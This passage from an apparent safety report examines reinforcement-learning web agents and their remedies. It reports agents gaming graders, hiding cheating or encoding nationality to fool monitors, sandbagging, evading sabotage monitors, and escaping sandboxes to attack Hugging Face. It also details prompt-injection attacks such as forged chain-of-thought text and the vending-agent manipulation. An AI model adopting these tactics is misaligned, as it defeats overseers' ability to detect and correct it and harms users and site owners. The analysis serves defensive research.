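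A designer could penalise mistakes instead. With a reward of 1 for the right ticket and −5 for a wrong one, paying is worthwhile only if the agent is more than five-sixths sure of the ticket. But the agent learns about the penalty by buying wrong tickets. A browser that blocks the payment button prevents those purchases, but it also stops the agent from practising the step where a mistake does the most harm. Developers can move that practice to a copy of the site if the copy is good enough.

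### Costs to site owners and their customers

Live training also puts load on websites. According to *WebHarbor*, Yang and colleagues' tasks covered 704 sites. If 54,000 runs were spread evenly, each site would get about 77, or roughly 700 to 1,100 turns at 9 to 14 turns per run. That would be a negligible load for a large shop's site. The visits were probably less even, but Yang and colleagues left out little-visited and unstable sites, which include some of those least able to handle the load. The load grows with every developer who trains this way and every experiment they repeat. The groups of attempts that are discarded during training add as much load as the rest.

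Besides adding page requests, an agent's attempts can harm a site's other customers. Suppose a railway holds a seat for ten minutes whenever a customer reaches the payment page. Eight parallel attempts that reach this page hold eight seats, and a real customer may find the train full. The grader checks only the agent's booking, so the return includes no penalty for the harm to that customer.

Many website owners also try to keep programs out. In the *WebHarbor* team's tests, bot detection blocked about 38% of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web, which uses live websites. Yang and colleagues used a CAPTCHA-solving service for testing, which bypasses the owner's choice to keep programs out. An outcome reward also favors bypassing blocks, since an agent that gets past one can earn 1 and an agent that respects it earns 0. Yang and colleagues' agent wrote about obstacles in 14.2% of its steps before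 reinforcement learning and in 23.7% late in training. Obstacles include harmless things such as pop-ups, so the increase does not show that the agent learned to evade blocks, but the reward would not have discouraged it from doing so.

Pages also contain other people's data, such as names, reviews and messages. Yang and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as their grader, so they sent recent screenshots to a second company. Masking keeps a page's text out of the weight update, but not the text the agent writes. If the agent copies a passenger's name into its chain of thought and the run succeeds, training makes the agent more likely to write that name again. The risk is small when the agent reads a public timetable, but larger when it reads someone's mailbox.

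### From copies to live pages

Copies of websites leave out some features of real sites. *WebForge* (2026) adds pop-ups, cookie notices and network delays to its generated sites, because test sites such as WebArena lack them. *WebHarbor* replaces some interactive maps and live tickers with static versions. Copies also have faults. Of 26 sites that the team's coding agents built in a pilot study, 13 had visual defects and 14 had broken or shallow interactions, such as buttons that did nothing.

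Live pages also change after training ends. When the *WebHarbor* team used WebVoyager, another live test, website changes had made 22% of its tasks out of date. *TimeWarp* (2026) hosts several versions of the same websites so that researchers can test how an agent handles a redesign. For training, people write a plan on one version, and a teacher agent carries it out on several.

*WebHarbor* compared four agents on live WebVoyager sites and on copies of them. All four scored higher on the copies, by 4.4 to 18.8 percentage points. GPT-5.1 had the largest gain, from 55.9% to 74.7%. Blocked and outdated tasks lower the live scores, so the difference does not measure skill alone. The four agents ranked in the same order on both, which would happen by chance one time in 24.

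A learned model of the web, often called a world model, can substitute for a copy and takes fewer resources. In *AdvSim2Real*, Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) trained an agent with 4 billion parameters inside such a simulator, then tested it on 150 form-filling tasks in a real browser, using pages they had made rather than live sites. Before training, the agent completed 74.9% of the tasks in the simulator but only 25.6% in the browser. After three rounds of practice on ordinary tasks, it completed 79.3% in the simulator and 44.4% in the browser.

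Practice in the simulator clearly carried over to the browser, but the simulator greatly overstated the agent's ability. It accepted malformed commands that the browser rejected, and it sometimes showed values that the agent had never entered. Grading also differed, as a language model judged the simulated runs, while a program checked the form that the agent submitted in the browser.

*WebHarbor* also comes closest to comparing training on copies of websites with training on live ones. The team took Yang and colleagues' model after its supervised warm start and kept their algorithm and judge, but trained on copies with different tasks. The table gives success rates in per cent.

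| Test | Warm start only | Then trained on live sites | Then trained on copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager (live) | 60.2 | 74.1 | 81.2 |
| Online-Mind2Web (live) | 47.0 | 67.0 | 70.4 |
| WebArena (self-hosted) | 26.1 | 20.4 | 28.8 |
| *WebHarbor* test set (copies) | 29.1 | 19.7 | 30.0 |

The lead on live sites may come partly from how the success rates were calculated. The team took the first two figures in each live row from Yang and colleagues, whose official rate includes tasks that a website blocked. For its own rate, the team left out invalid attempts. Still, an agent that practised only on copies of websites did well on live pages.

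In the last two rows, which do not have this problem, training on live sites surprisingly made the agent perform worse than the warm start alone. These tests include log-ins and tasks that change stored data, which are rare in live training. The agent trained on copies had practised such tasks, and its advantage over the live-trained agent was largest there.

These experiments all measure success, but none measures how safety changes when an agent moves from copies of websites to live ones. *WebHarbor* warns that a strong score on copies does not guarantee safe behaviour on live websites. The danger of hostile text is largely missing from ordinary copies, because nobody has a reason to plant it there.

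### Instructions and data in one stream

Prompt injection is text placed in a page or file to make an agent that reads it follow someone else's instructions. It works because a language model reads the developer's rules, the user's request, the agent's earlier reasoning and the current page as a single sequence of tokens, all of which can affect what it writes next. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to rank the developer above the user and the user above any web page. But this ranking is a learned tendency, and the right text can overcome it. According to Fortune (2025), the browser company Brave has warned that all AI-powered browsers are vulnerable.

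Hashmi and colleagues point out that the agent cannot ignore the page, because the page also holds the values and controls that the task requires. A railway's site might include instructions to choose a departure time and enter a surname, which the agent should follow. Someone might also plant a notice on the same page with an instruction to buy something else. The notice may look just like the site's own instructions, so the agent has to work out which instructions serve the customer's request.

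A prompt injection early in a task can redirect everything after it. Suppose a notice in the search results convinces the ticket agent that the customer now wants a gift voucher, and the agent writes this down as its subgoal. On the next page, it reads its own reasoning and takes sensible steps towards that subgoal by looking for vouchers, filling in the form and paying.

The agent's memory design can make recovery harder. An agent like Yang and colleagues' keeps its reasoning but only the latest screenshot, so the planted notice would leave the input after one turn while the subgoal would stay in its reasoning.

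OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test of the agent in its Atlas browser, using an inbox that contained a hostile email. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, took it as an instruction, and sent the user's boss a resignation letter instead of writing the reply.

Hostile text can also affect training. In Hashmi and colleagues' set-up, the judge reads the same untrusted pages as the agent. If a page led both to treat a voucher as the right purchase, the agent would receive a reward for buying it, and the training update would make the agent more likely to follow such pages in future.

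### Training the attacker

OpenAI found the resignation attack with a language model that it had trained by reinforcement learning to attack Atlas. The attacker proposes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the browser agent against it and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. The attacker revises the injection several times before submitting it. OpenAI chose reinforcement learning partly because a serious attack may succeed only after many steps, so the reward arrives late. The attacker led the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, and it found methods that OpenAI's human testers had not. OpenAI then trained the agent to resist these attacks and released the new version to all Atlas users, but it did not publish success rates.

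It has since published more about a successor. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe how OpenAI trained an attacker and a varied group of defenders at the same time:

1. A program picks a task, a defender, an aim for the attacker, and a place where an outsider could plausibly put text, such as one search result or the body of an email.
2. The attacker writes a text, tries it on the defender, sees what happens and revises it.
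3. The program checks the final text and gives a reward of 0 if it breaks the rules of the exercise.
4. The defender carries on with its task, with the text in place.
5. The attacker earns reward if it achieves its aim. The defender earns reward for resisting and completing its original task.
6. Reinforcement learning updates both.

Rewarding the defender for its original task matters because it could otherwise resist every attack by refusing to do anything. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often ended up using a narrow set of tricks. With several defenders, it learned to look for each one's weaknesses.

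One method it discovered exploits the single stream of text by planting text that imitates the defender's chain of thought. The defender then continues from the planted text as if it had written that reasoning itself.

OpenAI also tried the attacker, GPT-Red, on an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red posed as an administrator and got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50 as well, and cancel another customer's order.

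### How well trained agents resist

Older defences train a model on a fixed set of prompt injections. Hashmi and colleagues cite work in which attackers got past two such defences, StruQ and Meta SecAlign, by adapting to the trained model. They also cite WASP, a 2025 benchmark for web agents, on which injections at least partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases.

OpenAI included GPT-Red's attacks in the training of GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues report three main results for injections in material that the model reads while working:

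- GPT-Red attacked the model in scenarios from a 2025 red-teaming competition and could query it repeatedly. Less than 4% of its attempts succeeded.
- When the researchers reran attacks that people had written for that competition, none succeeded.
- On attacks and scenarios held out of training, the model resisted between just over 50% and 89%, depending on the set.

The third result is the weakest and probably the most informative about unfamiliar attacks. Those attacks had worked before, so they were harder than average, and grading errors account for some of the failures. The first test left out the safeguards that surround the model in a product, so real attackers might succeed less often. But GPT-Red also wrote the training attacks, so the 4% figure measures resistance to an attacker the model had trained against. OpenAI ran all three tests itself. Resisting other people's instructions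 also does not keep an agent within bounds by itself, since GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

Hashmi and colleagues tested their agent against an unfamiliar attacker. After the practice on ordinary tasks, they trained it for three more rounds against an attacker that could add one notice per run. The attacker's reward was

$$R_A=\frac{\sum_i c_i\,b_i\,v_i}{\sum_i c_i}-\text{a penalty for repetitive attacks}$$

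where $c_i$ is 1 if run $i$ succeeded without an attack, $b_i$ is 1 if the same run failed once the notice was there, and $v_i$ is 1 if the notice really appeared on the simulated page. If three of four clean runs succeed and the notice makes two of those three fail, the attacker earns 2/3 before the penalty. It earns nothing for failures that the agent would have produced anyway.

The table shows the percentage of the 150 tasks that the agent completed in the simulator. Kimi-K3, a much stronger model, had no part in the training.

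| Agent | No attack | Attackers from the training | Kimi-K3 as attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74.9 | 48.1 | 23.0 |
| After ordinary practice | 79.3 | 54.3 | Not tested |
| After adversarial training too | 81.3 | 57.5 | 30.7 |

Adversarial training did not make the agent worse at ordinary tasks. Ordinary practice also helped the agent under attack, even though it had not yet seen an injection and had earned reward for doing what clean pages told it. Adversarial training without that earlier practice reached 57.0% against the same attackers, so the benefits of the two kinds of training overlap.

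Against Kimi-K3, even the fully trained agent failed more than two-thirds of the tasks. That figure includes any runs in which the agent used up its twelve actions or made an ordinary mistake, so it doesn't measure how often Kimi-K3 took control. The simulator may also have dropped a button that the task needed when it added the notice. The researchers never tested the adversarially trained agent in a real browser, so its gains in resistance have been shown only in simulation.

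The 4% for GPT-5.6 is the share of attacks that achieved their aim against a leading model, while the 30.7% here is the share of tasks that a small model still completed, so the two figures are not comparable.

### Repeated attempts

Even a success rate of 4% per attempt is a risk, because attackers can try again. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 34% after 10 attempts, 50% after 17 and 98% after 100. An attacker who doesn't care which customer falls for the trick can plant one notice where 10,000 agents will read it and expect about 400 successes. Keeping the chance of any success in 1,000 attempts below 1% would require a rate of about 0.001% per attempt.

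Real attempts are not independent. If an injection always works on 4% of tasks and never on the others, repeating it on the same task doesn't help the attacker. But an attacker that learns from failures can do better than these figures. Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker that could see the results of its earlier attempts succeeded more often than one that made the same number of separate attempts.

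Defenders can learn from failed attacks too. OpenAI plans to use the ones it observes in training, but still considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Attackers can also hide failed attempts from defenders by practicing on their own copy of an agent. GPT-Red tested many messages in a simulation before it approached the real vending machine, and anyone monitoring the machine would not have seen those tests.

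## What reduces these risks, and how well does it work?

Developers can try to stop an agent from learning harmful behaviour, or they can limit the damage when it misbehaves anyway. Inoculation prompting, training against hostile text, and most changes to the reward are meant to change what the agent learns. Isolation limits the damage. Monitoring can be used for either purpose, which causes problems.

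### A cap on expected harm

A constrained Markov decision process gives the agent a second number at each step. Besides the reward $r_t$, the environment returns a cost $c_t$, which might be 1 for buying a wrong ticket and 0 otherwise. Training looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c_t\Big]\le d$$

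where $d$ is the cap on expected cost. With a fixed penalty, the designer has to decide how many correct tickets make up for a wrong one. With a cap, the designer decides how many wrong tickets are acceptable.

The usual way to solve this turns the cap into a penalty that adjusts itself. Write $J_R$ for the expected return, $J_C$ for the expected cost and $\lambda\ge 0$ for a number called the multiplier:

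$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big)$$

Training alternates between two updates:

1. An ordinary algorithm such as PPO improves the policy, using $r_t-\lambda c_t$ as the reward.
2. The program measures the average cost of recent runs and sets $\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(J_C-d)\big)$, where $\eta$ is a small step size.

The penalty grows while the agent is over the cap and shrinks while it is under.

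Suppose a hasty policy buys the right ticket in 80% of runs and a wrong one in 5%. A careful policy checks everything twice and often runs out of steps, so it buys the right ticket in only 60% of runs, but it never buys a wrong one. If these are the only two policies and wrong tickets are capped at 1% of runs, the agent does best by using the hasty policy in one run out of five and the careful policy in the rest, which gives 64% right tickets. The multiplier stays close to 4, the value at which the two policies score the same ($0.80-4\times0.05=0.60$).

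Most of the evidence comes from simulated robots. In 2019, Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei at OpenAI tested agents that had to reach goals while avoiding hazards. Agents trained on reward alone got high rewards by running into hazards, while agents trained with a multiplier kept their safety violations near the cap and got less reward. In 2023, Josef Dai and colleagues used the same method on a chatbot, with one learned model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. Neither experiment tested anything close to an agent that works for hours on other people's websites.

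The cap is also a weaker guarantee than it seems. It limits an average, so 54,000 training runs at a cap of 1% could still include 540 wrong purchases, and the agent will exceed the cap while the multiplier is still adjusting. A program must also be able to measure the cost. If it detects only half of the wrong purchases, the true rate can be 2% when the measured rate is 1%. Someone also has to think of the cost in advance, and before May 2026 hardly anyone would have thought to define one for leaving notes on a package server.

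### Alignment reward models

Developers cannot write a penalty for every possible harm, so they also use a trained model, called an alignment reward model, to review an agent's run and lower the reward for unsafe or dishonest behaviour, even if the run passes the task grader. In its technical report on the July attack, OpenAI said it was adding these models across its reinforcement learning runs and trying to make them more sensitive and more consistent. The report gives no results for them.

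Suppose eight agents attempt an impossible task. Four report honestly that it can't be done and get a reward of 0. The other four cheat, and the task grader gives each of them 1. The alignment model detects three of the cheats and subtracts 2 from each, leaving them with −1. Under GRPO, each honest report then has an advantage of 0.38, each detected cheat has −1.13, and the undetected cheat has 1.89. Training now favours honesty over detected cheating, but it reinforces the undetected cheat more strongly than any honest report.

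OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. It credits changes ranging from the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the reduction came from the grading. The UK AI Security Institute found the opposite trend in simulated hacking exercises, where Astra completed an attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. The rate fell substantially when the instructions put anything not listed off limits.

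Flag counts are also an uncertain measure of violations when a model's reasoning becomes harder to read, because a monitor may miss more of them. If a monitor caught 80% of Sol's violations and 40% of Astra's, Astra would receive half as many flags for the same conduct. OpenAI hasn't published numbers that would show whether this happened. Its monitors also look at actions, which should reduce the effect.

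### MONA: no credit for later results

When a hack needs preparation, an outcome reward reinforces the preparation too. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose to break this link. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. At each step, the agent learns to maximise only

$$r_{\text{MONA}}(s,a)=r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. In REINFORCE, this would mean weighting each action by its own score instead of the return of the whole run. The overseer has to judge the action from what seems likely to follow and must not look at what actually followed.

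The ticket agent can still learn to compare fares before paying, because the overseer can see why that helps. If the agent opens the grader's files, the overseer sees no benefit for the customer, and training doesn't reward that step for the high score a forged booking gets ten steps later.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both methods the same rewards within each setting. In one, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, but nobody checked whether they covered the problem. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that all had the same correct answer, so that trivial code would pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on proper tests. Across ten repetitions, training with MONA led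 to lower measured reward but better code.

In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model almost never set off the monitor, but it scored higher than it could have without using nationality. It had learned to describe the same finances in a warmer or cooler tone depending on the applicant's nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its performance dropped sharply. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and its performance did not change when the nationality did.

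In the third setting, a simple agent on a grid had to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the run when it detected a box going in. An ordinary agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box so that it could score with both, but the MONA agent did not.

Approval stops protecting against such plans when it depends on real results. When the researchers replaced the overseer's estimate with the outcome of letting a frozen copy of the model finish the loan task, the coded summaries reappeared.

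MONA does not prevent single-step hacks. In the programming task, the model could still have copied the expected answers into its code. It could also learn to make an action look good to the overseer. Developers have to keep each step small enough for someone to judge. Both experiments with language models had only two steps. The cost of the extra judgements looks manageable. In OpenWebRL, judging each of 43,200 runs once cost about $545 in total, so judging every turn, at nine turns a run, would cost about $5,000.

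MONA's larger drawback is weaker performance, because an agent trained with it won't learn a good strategy that its overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which experts at first took for a blunder. For today's systems, they recommend better monitoring instead of MONA, as long as people can still detect most hacks.

### Penalising bad thoughts

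Agents often write in their chain of thought that they are about to cheat, so it is an obvious thing to monitor. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4o read the reasoning of a stronger model that was learning to write software. GPT-4o caught far more reward hacking this way than a monitor that saw only the model's actions.

The researchers then added a penalty to the reward for cheating that the monitor detected. A little of this training made the agent cheat less and do better work, but with more training it still cheated at a significant rate and stopped writing about it. An agent can avoid the penalty by not cheating or by not mentioning that it cheats, and on a hard task it is easier to leave out the mention.

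For this reason, OpenAI's September 2026 training guidelines include a rule that automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. As a result, a grader will sometimes reward a hack that the model has admitted to in its reasoning. The rule also conflicts with the obvious way to build an alignment reward model, which would judge runs more accurately if it could read everything.

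Leaving the reasoning out of the reward may not be enough to stop a model from hiding information in it. In the loan experiment, the researchers once reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty by accident, so the model was rewarded for mentioning nationality. It still hid the nationality in the tone of its summaries, so in this case pressure to get the right result was enough to produce a code. Farquhar and colleagues think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training, and that this affected what it tried.

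### The decline in readable reasoning

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025), a joint paper by researchers from most of the leading laboratories, described the chain of thought as a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety. It used "monitorability" to mean how well a monitor can tell from a model's reasoning what the model is doing or about to do. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a later paper from OpenAI, measures this by multiplying the share of bad runs that a monitor catches by the share of good runs that it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 95% scores 0.855, and one that flags everything scores 0. The paper found that leading models were mostly but not perfectly monitorable, and that longer chains of thought were usually easier to monitor than short ones.

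A related measure is whether a model can change its reasoning on request, for example by solving a genetics problem without writing "chromosome". In March 2026, models mostly couldn't do this. OpenAI presented this as reassuring, because a model that can't control its reasoning can't easily disguise it. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives a success rate of 0.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking on reasoning chains of about 10,000 characters. When testers told GPT-5.2 to avoid the word "XOR", it used the word, noted the mistake, and then used the word four more times.

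Six months later, Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time on chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, as Financial Express reports. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 16.1% of the time, and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. These chains are shorter than those behind the 0.3% figure, which makes them easier to control, so the three later figures can be compared only with each other. When OpenAI told Astra that someone was monitoring its reasoning, it sometimes wrote much less. Some of its successful simulated attacks contained tool calls but no reasoning.

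OpenAI says that Astra is less monitorable than Sol. When researchers asked it to, Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected and could sometimes get sabotage past the company's internal monitors. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests that instruct the model to evade monitoring, and that it has seen no sign of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text. If that is right, Astra can hide only what it can work out without writing much down. But the decline in monitorability also showed up in OpenAI's standard evaluations. According to the system card, as quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. The post predicts that this kind of monitoring will probably stop working within a year.

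OpenAI expects the trend to continue. Its paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines what a model can do without written reasoning and how well it controls the reasoning it writes. Base models that predict text better can solve more without written reasoning, and some changes in architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. The March study, however, found that reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers reduced this control more than tenfold. Both results may be right, since "reinforcement learning" covers many kinds of reward, but together they rule out any simple rule about its effect on control.

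Astra's architecture has drawn criticism for this reason. It uses looped transformers, which pass the same text through some layers repeatedly and so do more computation before producing each token. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety researchers worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the method and extending it until nobody can read a model's reasoning.

There is one hopeful result. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. The quantity is the mutual information between the chain of thought $C$ and the output $Y$:

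$$I(C;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid C)$$

$H$ measures uncertainty. If half of a model's answers are hacks, reasoning that always reveals which ones carries one bit of information about whether an answer is a hack, while reasoning that reads the same in both cases carries none. The method doesn't use a monitor that the model could learn to fool. It improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become less readable, including one that researchers had trained against a monitor. However, reasoning in a private code would also count as informative, and the method has not been tested on a model as capable as Astra.

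### Monitors at work

In August 2026, OpenAI extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that check the network's internal activity at every token. They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which read the model's actions and any available reasoning. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computation used by the training and evaluations it covers. Because the classifiers don't depend on what the model writes, they may keep working when its reasoning becomes less informative, but OpenAI hasn't shown how well they would work without that reasoning.

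OpenAI also replayed the records of the July attack through the new system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This is strong evidence that the attack was detectable, but weaker evidence that the system would catch a future one, since OpenAI already knew what to look for and those agents had made no effort to hide their reasoning.

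In the September breach, the system flagged the model's internet access within 15 minutes, and someone began to review the alert three minutes later, but the run allegedly continued for two more hours. OpenAI says it has since built a control that cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. If staff had used it as soon as they saw the alert, the run would have ended less than 19 minutes after the breach.

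People hesitate partly because most alarms are false. Suppose one run in 100,000 contains a serious breach, and a monitor catches 90% of breaches but also flags one harmless run in a thousand. Fewer than 1% of its alarms are then real. OpenAI has investigators to filter out false alarms. Under its rules, staff who cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false should pause the activity.

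### Better tasks and a way to give up

An obvious remedy is to remove impossible tasks, which made cheating the only way to earn reward in several of the incidents at OpenAI. The September guidelines recommend that agents and people check training tasks for faults. OpenAI concedes that, at the scale of its training, unstable systems and subtle configuration errors make it hard to guarantee that an agent can solve every task in the intended way. If one task in a thousand is faulty, a million tasks include a thousand that can teach an agent to cheat.

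Developers can also reward the agent for reporting that it is stuck. Suppose success earns 1, an honest report earns 0.2 and any other failure earns 0. On an impossible task, the agent can then learn to report honestly, because that earns more than failing. But it also earns more on average by giving up on any task it solves less than 20% of the time, and it could have learned a lot from those tasks. A hack that earns 1 also still beats an honest report unless a grader catches it more than 80% of the time. Rewarding reports therefore helps most when the agent is unlikely to find a way to cheat or the grader is likely to catch it.

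*ImpossibleBench* gave already trained models the option to stop and refer the task to a person. This greatly reduced cheating in some models and had less effect on others. No published experiment has measured the effect of including such an option in training from the start.

### Thresholds for stopping

OpenAI plans to set limits on misbehaviour during a training run. Depending on the severity, staff would contain the model at once, correct the problem while training continues, or correct it before the next run. The guidelines also limit how often a model recognises that it is in a test. A run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*.

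A limit of this kind could have applied in the spring of 2026, when agents probed their surroundings more and more often during one training run. OpenAI has not said where it would set the limits, and a limit on flagged runs depends on the monitor flagging them accurately.

Stopping a run also leaves the reinforced behaviour in the weights. A developer can return to an earlier version of the model or train the behaviour away. Using the monitor's flags to train it away recreates the problem that Baker and colleagues found. Returning to an earlier version carries less of this risk, because choosing among a few saved versions selects much less strongly for behaviour the monitor misses than thousands of training updates do. Under the guidelines, developers should also track where a misaligned model's outputs went, since other models may have learned from them.

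### Isolation

During training, OpenAI's most capable models now browse a stored copy of the web instead of the live internet, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. The loss in performance may be small, since an agent trained on copies of websites in *WebHarbor* did well on live sites.

Isolation works even if the agent's aims are bad and its reasoning is unreadable. But training needs some supporting services, such as logging, and the agent might escape through any of them. When OpenAI's own agents tested these services, they found a way to get limited internet access through almost every one, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The company has fixed the flaws they found, but the agents may have missed others.

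Multiple layers of safeguards help most when they fail for different reasons. If three layers each independently let through one attempt in a hundred, one attempt in a million gets through all three. If a shared fault disables all of them in one case in a thousand, the rate rises to about one in a thousand. An agent that is good at finding software flaws is also a shared cause of failure, because it can use the same skill against each layer.

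Isolation also ends when people start to use the agent. An agent that books train tickets, for example, has to reach the railway's real website. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) therefore puts most weight on isolation and monitoring during training, and more on the model's own alignment and the controls around it once it is in use.

### Safety cases before training

In industries such as aviation and nuclear power, an operator may have to present a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) discusses how this practice might apply to deploying advanced AI. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposes starting earlier, during training. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue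 any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody has seen before.

Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run. The managers in charge of the run would answer for the case in their performance reviews. Developers would also keep tamper-proof records of what agents did. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and that its new requirements were slowing its releases.

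A safety case for training has to cover a model that doesn't exist yet, so it can't rely on tests of the finished agent. Developers have to argue instead that the agent could do little harm whatever it learned. For the ticket agent, the argument might be that it practises only on copies, that it cannot reach anything else, and that someone would stop it if it did. Each claim needs evidence, and the last one needs a working monitor. OpenAI calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases, so the decline in monitorability it reports for Astra weakens the safety case for training Astra's successors.

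The proposal also leaves the company to judge whether its own run is safe. Managers who want the run to go ahead commission the argument that it is safe, and their colleagues decide whether to accept it. The vetoes and the outside assessors who began work in November may partly counter this. The proposal is too recent to have produced any record of a refused run.

### Doing without the agent

All these remedies accept that the system will pursue rewards in the world. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed to build something else for the most capable systems, which they call a Scientist AI. It would explain and predict without acting. One part would generate theories that could account for the available data, and another would answer questions by weighing those theories:

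$$P(y\mid x,D)=\sum_h P(h\mid D)\,P(y\mid x,h)$$

Here $h$ is a theory, $D$ is the data, $x$ is the question and $y$ is a possible answer. Training would reward accurate probabilities, not completing tasks or bringing about results in the world. This is the same idea as the disinterested predictor described by LawZero, the organisation Bengio founded.

Such a system could also serve as a guard for agents. Before the ticket agent acts, the predictor estimates the chance of harm, and a program blocks the action if the chance is too high. Suppose a theory with a 10% probability implies that a command has a 50% chance of damaging the railway's records, while every other theory implies no damage. The estimated chance of harm is then 5%. A system that used only its most probable theory would allow the command, but a guard with a 1% limit would block it, even though it is probably harmless.

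The commercial objection to offering predictors instead of agents is that people pay for agents. A predictor can forecast which train will be cheapest, but the customer wants the ticket bought. A company that sold only predictions would be competing with companies that complete the booking.

The technical objection is that anyone can turn a good predictor into an agent with a few lines of code. The program asks about every possible next action and takes the one that looks best:

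$$a_t=\arg\max_a\,P(\text{success}\mid h_t,a)$$

where $h_t$ is now the record of the run so far. This is planning in Sutton and Barto's sense, with the predictor as the environment model. If "success" means that the grader accepts the booking, the program will choose to alter the booking record whenever the predictor honestly reports that this would work. Nothing in the predictor has gone wrong. Bengio and colleagues' answer is to keep the guard in place around any such use, which requires that whoever runs the predictor wants the guard there.

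The proposal therefore addresses goals that a system acquires by accident, but does little about people who build agents on purpose. No working system based on it matches today's leading agents, so nobody knows how much predictive ability would be lost by using this design.

Different kinds of evidence support these remedies, and researchers have tested only a few against a capable agent that was trying to get around them.

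| Remedy | What it addresses | Strongest evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on expected cost | Harms that a program can measure | Simulated robots kept costs near the cap | Unforeseen harms; harm during learning |
| Alignment reward models | Hacks that the task grader would reward | About half as many serious flags for Astra as for Sol, after several changes at once | Hacks that the model misses, which training then favours |
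| MONA | Hacks that need preparation | Three controlled comparisons by Farquhar and colleagues | Single-step hacks; long tasks; strategies that overseers don't understand |
| Reading the reasoning | Misconduct that actions alone don't reveal | Alarm more than 30 hours before the breach, in a replay of the July attack | Reasoning that is hidden or absent |
| Solvable tasks and a way to give up | Pressure to cheat when honest work earns nothing | Less cheating by some finished models in *ImpossibleBench* | Hacks that still pay more than an honest report |
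| Stopping thresholds | Misconduct that grows during training | No published results | Where to set them; what remains in the weights |
| Isolation | Harm to outsiders during training | Flaws that OpenAI's own agents found and the company repaired | Flaws that nobody has found; use after release |
| Safety cases | Runs that start without evidence of safety | Long use in other industries | Independence of the reviewers; reliance on monitors |
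| Scientist AI | Goals acquired through reward | Theoretical argument only | Demand for agents; programs that turn it into one |
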